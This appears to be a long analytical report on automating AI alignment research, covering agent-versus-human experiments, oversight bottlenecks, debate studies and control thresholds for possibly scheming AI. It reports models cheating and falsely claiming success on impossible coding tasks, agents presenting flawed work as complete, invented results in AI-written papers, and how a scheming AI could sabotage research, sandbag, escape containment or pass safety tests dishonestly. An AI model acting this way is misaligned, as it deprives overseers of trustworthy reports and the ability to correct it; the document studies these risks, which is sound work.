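The August experiment's most striking results are on deception, where Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. The 85% is an average across several runs, counting only the best method found in each run's long search. In one run the agents submitted more than 150 attempts. The 20% is the average of six human proposals, good and bad. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal. If that means a score one-fifth higher, the best human proposal closed about 70% of the gap, and most of the apparent fourfold advantage disappears. Even comparing the two best methods favours the agents somewhat, because scores are noisy and the best of 150 attempts has usually had some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

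The human researchers also had no chance to try an idea and revise it. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours each, at $150 an hour. They could not correct a badly chosen setting after submitting a proposal, whereas an agent could fix the same mistake in its next attempt. The scoring rule penalized such mistakes heavily. For three of the seven faults, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

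For this reason, Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. They also warn that researchers at frontier companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas. Still, the best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

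The experiment also tested whether the agents benefit from human direction. Thirty runs began with a human proposal, thirty let the agents choose their own starting point, and the two groups performed about equally well. Both groups began by reading the published research, however, so this result does not show that the agents can do without human ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one known technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey in a single trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%.

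The agents were therefore mostly refining people's existing ideas. That may be enough for a delay of a few weeks, but over a longer delay they could run out of good published ideas to refine. There are some signs that they could find their own. When a second AI model rejected any proposal that wasn't novel enough, the winning methods were rated more novel than the human proposals and matched or beat the ordinary runs on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

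### Research without a score

In all three experiments, the agents received a score after each attempt, so they could tell whether they were getting closer. Open-ended questions are fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks with no clear test of success, such as judging whether a safety argument is sound. The researcher has to decide what would count as an answer and whether the evidence is good enough. Chen and colleagues chose known faults partly because public benchmarks exist for them, and contrast them with problems such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. Anthropic says it picked its April problem because a single objective measure made it unusually easy to automate, and that most alignment problems are messier.

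Anthropic suggests two ways in which progress on scored tasks might carry over. Agents may lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, but they could compensate by running enough cheap experiments to find the right idea. That only works if someone can recognise the right idea, and Anthropic accepts that evaluation could become the main bottleneck. Its second, more ambitious suggestion is that agents could find weak-to-strong methods that work across many domains, which developers could then use to train agents to evaluate fuzzy work. The April methods do not yet work that broadly, since they transferred poorly to code and to Claude Sonnet 4.

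### Automation inside the companies

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research AI now does, and the table gives the newest ones. These figures are self-reported and cover AI research in general, with no separate figure for alignment.

| Measure | Company | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Anthropic | over 90% (November 2026) | |
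| Share of research work that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | 26% (August) | under 1% (February) |
| Agent workdays for each human workday | OpenAI | 5.7 (October) | 3.1 (mid-August) |
| Tasks of 2–4 hours that agents complete without human intervention | OpenAI | 46% (October) | 23% (March) |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours that agents complete without human intervention | OpenAI | 35% (October) | 13% (March) |

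Most of these measures describe activity. Pistillo and colleagues, who collect the Anthropic figures, note that relying on such numbers risks rewarding quantity over quality, and that several are close to their maximum. Once Claude writes over 90% of the code, that share can hardly rise further, even if research gets much faster. The "leads" figure is more informative. It refers to work in which Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic reports that Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any part of the research the company measured.

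eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI calculates agent workdays by adding up the running time of all its agents, including those launched by other agents, and dividing by eight hours. An hour spent on a dead end therefore counts as much as an hour spent solving the problem. Accounts also differ on whether the October figure is per human workday or, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports, per calendar day, so the rise from 3.1 may compare different units.

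The completion rates in OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), come closer to measuring useful work. They imply that agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks in both groups. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may also reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the software that serves finished models. It also notes that agents often present work as complete when it contains mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

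In OpenAI's report, staff who worked on safety monitoring and on post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour, credited people with every idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers, however, said they had developed ideas for the newer model in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI also reports that documented contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. It attributes the rise to hiring and to existing staff moving into the field, so the increase is not evidence of a high research multiplier.

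The best outside check so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

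Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that people's impressions of their own speed are an unreliable measure of the research multiplier. People may overestimate the gain, or their work may wait on experiments that AI does not speed up. The gap may also arise because the 1.9 covers a whole year, while the 12 describes only the newest tools. In an earlier review of Anthropic's safety reporting, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about risk, partly because few people took part and respondents to such surveys tend to be poorly calibrated.

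Outsiders cannot fully check the 1.9 figure either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said that it is hard to tell exactly how much, in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but disagrees with Anthropic in considering it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

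All of this concerns how fast AI is becoming more capable. It gives no reason to think that the pace of alignment research has also doubled.

### What multiplier the evidence supports

None of the experiments measured a research multiplier directly, because the human researchers in April stopped at 0.23 and those in August never ran an experiment. The experiments' results still allow rough estimates. The hourly figures for April assume the two researchers worked eight hours a day.

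| Comparison | People | Agents | Agents relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: PGR gained per calendar day | 0.033 | 0.148 | 4.5 times |
| April: PGR gained per hour of labour | 0.0021 | 0.0009 | 0.45 times |
| August: hours to reach the best human score | up to 8 | 6.4 | at most 1.25 times as fast |
| August: cost of an hour's work | $150 | $4 | about 1/38 |

In April the agents made progress about 4.5 times as fast as the human team. This estimate could be too low, because the last part of a gap is often the hardest to close. It could also be too high, because the two researchers only tuned existing methods and had no chance to continue. Per hour worked, each agent achieved less than half as much as each person. The agents were faster overall because there were nine of them and they worked through the night. A larger team of agents might be faster still, until they began to duplicate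 each other's work.

The August figures are harder to turn into a multiplier. The agents overtook the best human proposal in about the time a researcher had to write one, but they also trained and tested their methods in that time. The number of methods they tried may be a better guide. A researcher who could devise, code and test two methods a day would need 15 working weeks to try the 150 methods that five agents tried in at most two days. By that measure, the five agents together were more than 35 times as fast. The gain in progress is probably much smaller, because many of the methods were small variations, most of which a good researcher would have skipped.

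For scored tasks, the evidence supports a multiplier of about 5, and perhaps a few tens where success depends on trying many variations, but not 100 or 500. Even the multiplier of 5 applies only to the search for a method. People still had to choose the faults and build the scoring system, and they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered in August. If that preparation takes as long as the search would have taken a person, the whole project can go at most twice as fast. At a multiplier of 5, a three-month delay would add 1.25 research-years of progress, and only on problems that already have a good benchmark.

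We can't estimate a multiplier for fuzzy tasks from the evidence, because nobody has a measure of progress for comparing people with agents. Agents may still save a researcher time by writing the code and running the experiments, but a person then has to check whether the result is sound. If it is wrong, checking it could take more time than the agents saved.

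## How human checking limits the speed-up

AI agents may produce a result in an hour that people need weeks to check. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that checking work is easier than producing it, including in academic research. An audience member gave the example of digital signatures, which anyone can verify but which are very hard to forge without the secret key. Few research results are that easy to check. If checking a result takes people a tenth of the work of producing it, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to tenfold.

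Hiring more reviewers solves only part of the problem. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* distinguishes throughput, the number of judgements reviewers can make on a fixed budget, from latency, the time each judgement takes to arrive. A larger staff can review more results at once, but if one result takes a month to understand and the next experiment depends on it, that experiment still has to wait a month.

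### What people can test and what they can only argue about

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved, as in the three experiments with AI agents in 2026. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well run, whether an interpretation fits the data, and what that interpretation predicts. He includes mathematics in normal science because people have reliable methods for checking proofs. In conceptual research, no experiment or proof can settle the question before someone has to act on the answer, so people can only think about it and argue. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

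Work can involve a deep new idea without being conceptual research in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but other physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. In alignment, researchers can test whether training a model against bad intentions in its written reasoning stops it from cheating or only teaches it to hide the intentions. They cannot yet test in the same way whether a list of threats, or an argument that a future system is safe, leaves something out.

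Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical alignment research than about conceptual research because people have a good record of judging normal science. Alignment researchers also have an advantage over, say, neuroscientists because they can inspect and alter the systems they study and run experiments at computer speed. In conceptual research, experts often disagree for decades.

Mathematics helps only after someone has stated the question mathematically. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) considers this step one of the main bottlenecks. An AI can suggest 20 ways to define deceptive alignment, but a person has to judge which one captures the real concern. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to automate well-specified technical work almost completely within 6–12 months, but to provide only about a twofold boost in formulating questions over the next 18 months.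 He bases this largely on conversations with people in the field, and calls the quantitative evidence on formulating questions thin.

### Judging the work and judging how it came about

Carlsmith also separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist can decide whether to trust a string theory textbook by reading it and checking its claims. Someone who cannot follow the physics can still check the reputations of the professors who wrote the book and whether other experts reviewed it.

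Most real evaluation combines checking the work with judging whether to trust whoever produced it. A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that an employee hides on purpose, which is fine as long as the manager has good reason to trust the employee. People usually have much more evidence that they can trust their human colleagues than that they can trust AI systems, so they need to examine AI-written work more closely.

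Studying how an AI behaves as tasks get harder is one way to get evidence about the process. Suppose people can check answers to physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2, but not 3. They can train the AI on problems of difficulty 1 and see whether it also does well at difficulty 2. If it does, they have some reason to trust it at difficulty 3. Tools for reading a model's internal reasoning could add more evidence, but a scheming AI could distort both kinds.

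People can also use AI to help them judge the output, an approach called scalable oversight. They might split a difficult judgement into easier parts, or have two AIs debate a question while a person decides which is right. Carlsmith doubts that this would work for arbitrarily large gaps in expertise. He finds it hard to imagine a crowd of ordinary online workers evaluating new string theory, even with AIs debating it. But automated alignment research doesn't have to start with superhuman work. At first it needs only oversight good enough for research at the level of the best human experts, which is much easier to achieve.

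### Starting with the checkable part

He proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using large amounts of it to find out which evaluation methods can be trusted on conceptual work. Many of these tests need a question whose answer the experimenters know and the judges don't. For example, developers could leave recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can use the AI to reproduce them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and measure how much a debate between AIs helps those readers. For questions about the future, they could use events from after the AI's training data ends.

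Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a safe, expert-level AI researcher without major conceptual advances that they cannot test. That AI could then do the conceptual work that superintelligence requires. But he accepts that any argument for trusting the AI researcher is itself partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk.

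He also expects commercial pressure to help. Companies want AI to do work that is hard to judge in fields such as biology and business strategy, so they have reasons to improve evaluation even if they don't care about alignment. But they may prefer to automate capabilities research first and solve the harder evaluation problems later, when systems are more dangerous. A failed training run also does less harm than a flawed safety case. If the delay is short, the tests of oversight take up part of it, and conceptual research cannot run at full speed until they are finished.

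### How honest agents could produce a false safety case

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. In their model, people and one generation of agents study the next generation and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming. If that probability looks high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess the generation after them. A serious error at one step can therefore affect every later step.

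Researchers want to know whether a powerful system would cause serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it the chance and watch. Instead they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and probes of a model's internals. Someone then has to judge how much those results reveal about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues think that people make systematic errors on fuzzy tasks like this one, which averaging more human opinions would not remove.

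Training on human approval makes these errors harder to see because it removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents can then make fewer visible mistakes without making fewer serious ones. Current models already misreport difficult work. The paper cites company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The testers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody knows that about an open research question.

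Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file *scheming_test.py*, which reveals to the model under test that researchers are checking it for scheming. Later research may rely on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow. Agents will also write far more than people do, so reviewers will be under pressure to read quickly. Once agents design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure could distort every study that tries to improve scores on it.

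Even if every paper is right within its stated uncertainty, combining them can lead to a badly wrong conclusion. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a new agent is scheming, then reads ten papers with reassuring results. An agent that isn't scheming would always produce such a result, while a schemer would produce one a third of the time. If the papers are independent, a schemer would produce all ten results only about once in 59,000 tries, so the estimated risk falls from 50% to about 0.002%.

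Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, in which case a schemer would pass every test. The risk is then about 0.1/(1 + 0.1), or 9%, more than 5,000 times the first estimate. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would leave the risk at 9%. Only research on the theory itself could lower it, so a workforce that produces 100 times as many papers may add almost nothing to safety.

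Shared theories are one source of such correlations. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, and human reviewers share biases too. Some connections may be impossible to see by comparing papers two at a time. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

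Human alignment research has many of these faults too. Human researchers also write to please reviewers and follow the same fashions as each other. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and argue only that automation makes the faults worse. They give reasons to expect more hidden errors in AI-written alignment research than in human work, but they do not measure the difference or estimate its size. Carlsmith adds that anyone who thinks humans could solve alignment unaided already assumes that humans can recognise good alignment research, at least when other people produce it.

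In most sciences, weak judgement does less harm than in alignment research because later work exposes mistakes. Physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because if an assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

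### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to improve human judgement by choosing and training reviewers carefully, making agents point out their important decisions, and organising structured discussions among experts. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to help but not to be enough, because some research will be too hard for people to evaluate however well they organise the review.

Another option is to train agents on tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill to carry over to harder ones. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design a new test that reveals dishonesty. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict something else. People also can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can judge the new test. Carlsmith's series of increasingly hard problems gives some evidence,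 but people can never check the hardest ones. To know whether the skill carries over to those, they would need a reliable theory of how training generalises or a way to judge the hard task itself.

Scalable oversight is meant to provide that judgement by breaking the task into parts, but some parts still have no clear answer. A person may still have to decide how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to a much larger one, and experts may disagree. This could be acceptable if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

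Putting the parts back together is harder still. In its standard form, debate treats a claim as a series of deductions, so one faulty step is enough to reject it. A safety assessment combines many uncertain, related pieces of evidence, and possibly none of them is decisive. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes map these relationships with Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of one claim depends on others. This may help with known dependencies, but the dangerous ones are those missing from the diagram because nobody has noticed them.

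Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the rest, and its accuracy would show how much information the new studies preserved. People would have far less to read and fewer correlations to account for. But if the original papers all rely on the same false assumption, the second agent could predict their conclusions perfectly without anyone noticing the assumption.

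### How often reviewers catch flaws

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes testing safety researchers directly by giving them faulty AI outputs without warning and seeing whether they notice the flaws. If they miss simple flaws, it would be unwise to expect them to catch subtle ones. The author now thinks the experiment mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might. Nobody seems to have published a completed version for alignment research, so the best evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

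*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites controlled trials in which reviewers found only between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted in a manuscript. Training the reviewers helped little. This supports the argument that human research is badly checked too, but it also means that human review would be a weak check on a much larger number of papers.

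The largest human review of AI-written research in 2026 suggests how human checking might limit the speed-up. *FARS* (2026) describes a fully automated research system that wrote 166 papers on AI in 417 hours (about 17 days), at a cost of roughly $1,120 each. Thirteen of the papers were about AI safety and alignment, though the system had not been given that topic. In the review period that followed, which lasted about three weeks, 55 volunteers with reviewing experience wrote 282 usable reviews. These covered 140 of the papers, and nobody reviewed the other 26.

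The reviewers had access to the code, logs and raw data, and reported integrity problems such as invented results or citations in 27.9% of the papers they reviewed. No one had planted errors, so the study can't show how many problems they missed. They were more confident when rejecting weak papers than when endorsing better ones. Among the 95 papers with at least two reviews, about a quarter received ratings at least two levels apart on a six-level scale. Reviewers at major machine-learning conferences disagree about as much, but a developer deciding which results to build on would want reviewers to agree more often.

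Experts also disagree when they only have to choose the better of two reports. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with relevant graduate training each compared one pair of AI-written research reports. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. An AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. The study used only ten pairs. The AI judge's agreement with experts also doesn't prove that it is accurate, since an AI trained on human opinions may share the experts' mistakes.

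Auditing seems to work much better with access to the research process. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites Luo and colleagues' audit of AI-produced research, which used a balanced set of sound and flawed cases. Auditing the manuscript alone was 53.7% accurate, barely better than guessing. Adding records of how the work was done raised accuracy to 81.5%. This is good evidence for Carlsmith's advice to examine the process as well as the output, though almost one verdict in five was still wrong.

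AI can do part of this checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This is worrying for safety cases, where a threat that nobody considered may matter more than any false statement.

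The combined score of 93 also makes pooling look easier than it is, because it counts an error as found if any one system flagged it, and Litvak did not measure false alarms. A reviewer who has to investigate hundreds of false alarms may save little time. When AI judges vote on a verdict instead, similar models often make the same mistake. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, one panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes. Africa also lists correlated juries among the unexpected obstacles to research on debate at Google DeepMind. Adding AI reviewers therefore helps most when they tend to make different mistakes.

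How much checking people can delegate also depends on the type of error. The same survey cites automated verifiers that found nearly all planted failures in how an experiment was run when they had its logs, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. People could probably delegate the first kind of check now, which would spare reviewers much routine work, but they would still have to work out what the results mean.

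### The guess that oversight allows tenfold but not a hundredfold

The LessWrong post's guess for conceptual work is that AI-assisted oversight allows a multiplier of 10 but not 100. The post assumes that a company wants at most a 5% chance of losing control if its AIs are scheming. To meet that limit, people would have to monitor the AIs' reasoning, read their research, learn the new techniques and build new intuitions. According to the post, this is roughly as hard as doing the research themselves, so any tenfold gain would have to come from scalable oversight such as debate.

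No experiment or calculation supports either number, but converting them to working hours shows how much they differ. At 10x, a person has 200 hours to check work that would have taken a researcher a 2,000-hour year. At 100x they have 20 hours, and at 500x they have four. Someone might master a year's worth of unfamiliar conceptual work in 200 hours. To do it in 20, they would need a method for quickly finding the few points the conclusion depends on.

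In theory, debate could provide such a method. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal protocols that need only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim, but they rely on an efficient algorithm to do most of the verifying. The paper itself studies the case where a person does the verifying and may make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Someone would have to measure both rates for conceptual alignment research before the theory could justify a multiplier of 100.

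Experiments with real judges give debate more modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. The judges were not experts in the ten scientific and technological topics, and about half began with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in short turns. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

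Debate helped, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Panels of judges with weighted votes did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These mixed results weaken the hope that developers can remove the delay by replacing the human judge with a weaker, trusted AI.

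The questions were also about established facts, whereas questions in new conceptual research may have no known answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but every method became less successful as that system grew stronger. A multiplier of 10 measured with today's models might therefore shrink with later ones unless the overseers also improve.

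Carro and colleagues measured accuracy, but a test of the tenfold guess would also have to measure time. Researchers could have an AI write solutions, some with planted flaws, to conceptual problems that experts have recently settled and the AI has not seen. Teams of non-experts would then check the solutions with and without AI help. The multiplier is the total person-hours that experts needed to solve the problems, divided by the total person-hours that the teams need to check the solutions as reliably as experts would. If the multiplier is near 100, the guess is too low. If the teams never reach the experts' reliability, a fast check has no value and even 10 is too high.

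Such a test could not show that an oversight method works for superintelligence, because it needs problems that people have already solved. It could still rule out some methods early and with few resources. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests similar experiments, including one in which an AI hides errors across a collection of papers and a team with its own AI assistants tries to find them. This would test whether people can notice shared mistakes that they could not see in a single paper.

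### What slow checking does to a short delay

If people check everything and achieve a multiplier of 10, the LessWrong post's workload of 25 to 125 research-years takes 2.5 to 12.5 years, far longer than the three months the post allows.

Much of the workload may be empirical and go faster, but the conceptual part can determine the schedule. Suppose only 5 of 25 research-years are conceptual. At a 100x speed-up, the 20 empirical research-years take about ten weeks. At 10x, the 5 conceptual ones take six months, so the whole project takes at least that long even if both kinds of work proceed at the same time. With only the twofold speed-up that Africa expects in formulating questions, the conceptual work would take two and a half years. After a three-month delay, the experiments would be finished, but people would still be debating what they mean.

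Letting research continue while people review it, as Carlsmith suggests, avoids some of the waiting, and people may never need to read most of the papers. But before developers train or deploy a more dangerous system, someone has to check every result on which its safety depends. If an early result is wrong, the agents may have to redo whatever they built on it. Continuous review works best when mistakes are rare and quick to find, and the experiments on human reviewers give little reason to assume they will be.

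If humans still do the checking, calendar time keeps much of its value, and a delay of a few weeks helps mainly with empirical work. For a few weeks to be enough, developers would also have to delegate most of the conceptual checking to AIs. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research discusses how to make AIs aligned and effective on open-ended tasks that are extremely hard to check. If the checking were delegated, people would rely mostly on evidence about the AIs, gathered before the work began.

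Better checking methods can help long before anyone is ready to delegate all of the checking. If a year of experiments with debate and other forms of oversight raised the multiplier on conceptual work from 10 to 20, every later month in the window would produce twice as much conceptual work. Researchers can begin these experiments now, with systems whose mistakes they can still catch.

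## When AI systems are useful for the research and still safe to rely on

The window opens when AI substantially speeds up alignment research, and closes when developers can neither verify that their best AI is loyal nor limit the harm it could do if it isn't. Both points depend on how capable AI is, so estimating their dates requires a forecast of how fast AI will improve. The more AI labour speeds up capabilities research, the shorter the window will be, unless developers stop advancing capabilities before it closes.

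### Useful before dangerous

In what Carlsmith calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot", AI systems do a great deal of good safety research but have no way to cause a catastrophe, even through the research itself. He explains the idea in a 2025 talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI a developer has built, and the safety range is the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. The developer's task is to keep the frontier below the safety range all the way to superintelligence.

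AI labour can advance the frontier by building better AI. It can also improve alignment, risk assessment and coordination, which raise the safety range or hold the frontier back.

Carlsmith expects that any AI that could take control from people could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. A rogue AI would eventually need that ability, since it would face its own alignment problem when building successors. So for at least a while before anyone loses control, someone will probably have AI that could do the research.

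Getting the AI to do the research is a separate problem, because a scheming AI could hold back or sabotage its work. Carlsmith has met people who believe that any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. One argument is that such work requires long-term goals and awareness of its own situation, and that an AI with both will scheme. Another is that an AI this capable would start asking what it really wants and find that the answer conflicts with human values. If either argument is right, AI starts scheming at about the point it becomes useful, and developers can safely rely on it for research only while they can contain a system that is working against them.

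Carlsmith argues that although alignment research as a whole has a long-term aim, an AI can contribute to it through limited tasks with short-term targets. In April 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming. He also thought it plausible that the first AIs to do expert-level research, if they arrived soon, would be similar enough to those models not to scheme either.

Developers would have to take several precautions to get safe work out of an AI that may be scheming: check its output for sabotage, stop it from deliberately underperforming, and block other routes to harm, such as escape or manipulation of staff. Carlsmith considers relying on such an AI very dangerous and would accept it only temporarily, to produce enough research to rule out scheming in later systems. People can check experiments more reliably than conceptual work, so these precautions could let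 developers keep using AI safely for empirical research after they can no longer do so for conceptual research.

### Three thresholds and their order

The 2026 alignment roadmap that Greenblatt wrote with Thomas Larsen for the ai2040 plan covers the same range with three thresholds:

- Initial transformative AI makes the labour in AI research more than three times as fast, or can do almost the whole job of a fairly senior research engineer as that job was in early 2025. Weaker systems neither pose major existential risks directly nor speed up safety work very much.
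- The minimum for handoff is the level of general ability at which handoff could work if the AI were also aligned. Such an AI can at least automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work. It may still be scheming, because the threshold measures only ability.
- The maximum for control is the highest capability at which people can contain a possibly scheming AI at an acceptable cost. Beyond it, either the AI can defeat the safeguards or the safeguards cost more than its work is worth.

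The first threshold applies to AI research in general, and Greenblatt expects safety research to speed up less. In one estimate, he calculates the safety multiplier by raising the multiplier for AI research labour to the power of 0.6. A threefold speed-up in AI research then makes safety research 3^0.6, or about 1.9, times as fast, so a month's delay at the lower edge adds less than two months' worth of human research. If AI research ran 15 times as fast, the level he associates with superhuman coding, safety research would run about 5 times as fast.

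Larsen's 80% interval for the speed-up in AI research at the minimum for handoff runs from 5x to 100x. By the same rule, safety research would speed up by roughly 2.6x to 16x. Even that may be too high, because Greenblatt expects safety research to fall slightly further behind once AI passes superhuman coding. If progress sped up as much as labour, the alignment research done per capability step would drop from about 0.64 research-years at the first threshold to 0.34 at 15x and 0.16 at 100x. In the upper part of the window, more alignment research therefore gets done per month but less per capability step.

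Let *U* be the capability level at which AI becomes useful for alignment research, *H* the minimum level for handoff, and *C* the maximum level for control. If developers cannot verify an AI's loyalty at all, the order of these three levels determines their options.

| Order of thresholds | What developers can do |
|---|---|
| *U* < *H* < *C* | Build AI capable enough for handoff while they can still contain it, and use it to prepare the handoff |
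| *U* < *C* < *H* | Use contained AI for a while, but lose control before any AI is capable enough for handoff |
| *U* just below *C* | Use contained AI only briefly, with little room for error about either threshold |
| *C* < *U* | Nothing useful, because AI becomes uncontrollable before it can help |

If developers can verify loyalty up to a level *V* above *C*, *V* replaces *C* in the table. The window runs from *U* to the higher of *V* and *C*, and is empty if both are below *U*. Greenblatt and Larsen expect *C* to be above *H*, but call this uncertain. Developers could also misjudge *C*, since a scheming AI has no reason to reveal that it can now defeat the safeguards.

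### Good at coding before good at judgement

An AI may be excellent at one kind of research and poor at another, which the table leaves out by treating capability as a single scale. Greenblatt and Larsen expect AI to be comparatively weak at safety work that is hard to check, and think current systems are already better at coding and AI research than at safety research. They also warn that in philosophy, AI is good at producing text that only looks like a valid argument. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work to train on.

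Suppose general capability runs from 0 to 100. AI can automate capabilities research at 60, containment fails at 75, and AI does conceptual safety work at expert level only from 80. Between 60 and 75, developers have an excellent assistant for experiments. But by the time AI can do the conceptual work, they can no longer contain it, so they can't safely rely on it for that work unless they can verify its loyalty. They would also have little time to react, because automated capabilities research would be driving progress from 60 onwards. The roadmap similarly argues that if handoff requires conceptual research and AI is particularly bad at it, capabilities research may already be running extremely fast by the time handoff becomes possible.

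In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt treats conceptual ability as a requirement for handoff. The AIs in charge would have to anticipate safety problems and make strategic decisions with little feedback, as well as automate AI research. People could compensate for some of the AIs' weaknesses at first, for instance by making the strategic decisions until later AIs could. That works only as long as no rival is moving too fast for people to make those decisions in time.

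The gap may turn out to be smaller than this. In 2025, Carlsmith already found frontier AI better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual research doesn't have to wait for experiments.

Greenblatt and Larsen suggest training AI directly in conceptual reasoning, so that it gains this ability at a lower level of general capability. The training tasks would be hard for the AI to check while it works but possible for people to check afterwards. For example, an AI might design a rocket without running any tests, and people would then see whether the rocket works. For theoretical alignment research, the AI could try to rediscover results that research groups have not published. They hope that some conceptual reasoning skills are general, so that practice on physics also improves work on alignment. In the example above, if AI could do expert-level conceptual work at 70 instead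 of 80, it would be both useful for the research and safe to rely on between 70 and 75.

The roadmap acknowledges that this is capabilities research, which could speed up AI progress and increase the risk of misalignment. Scheming draws on some of the same skills. For example, an AI that is better at anticipating how a safety test might fail is also better placed to pass it dishonestly. If the training lowered the capability level needed for conceptual work from 80 to 70, but also lowered the level at which containment fails from 75 to 65, there would still be no level at which an AI is both useful for that work and safe to rely on.

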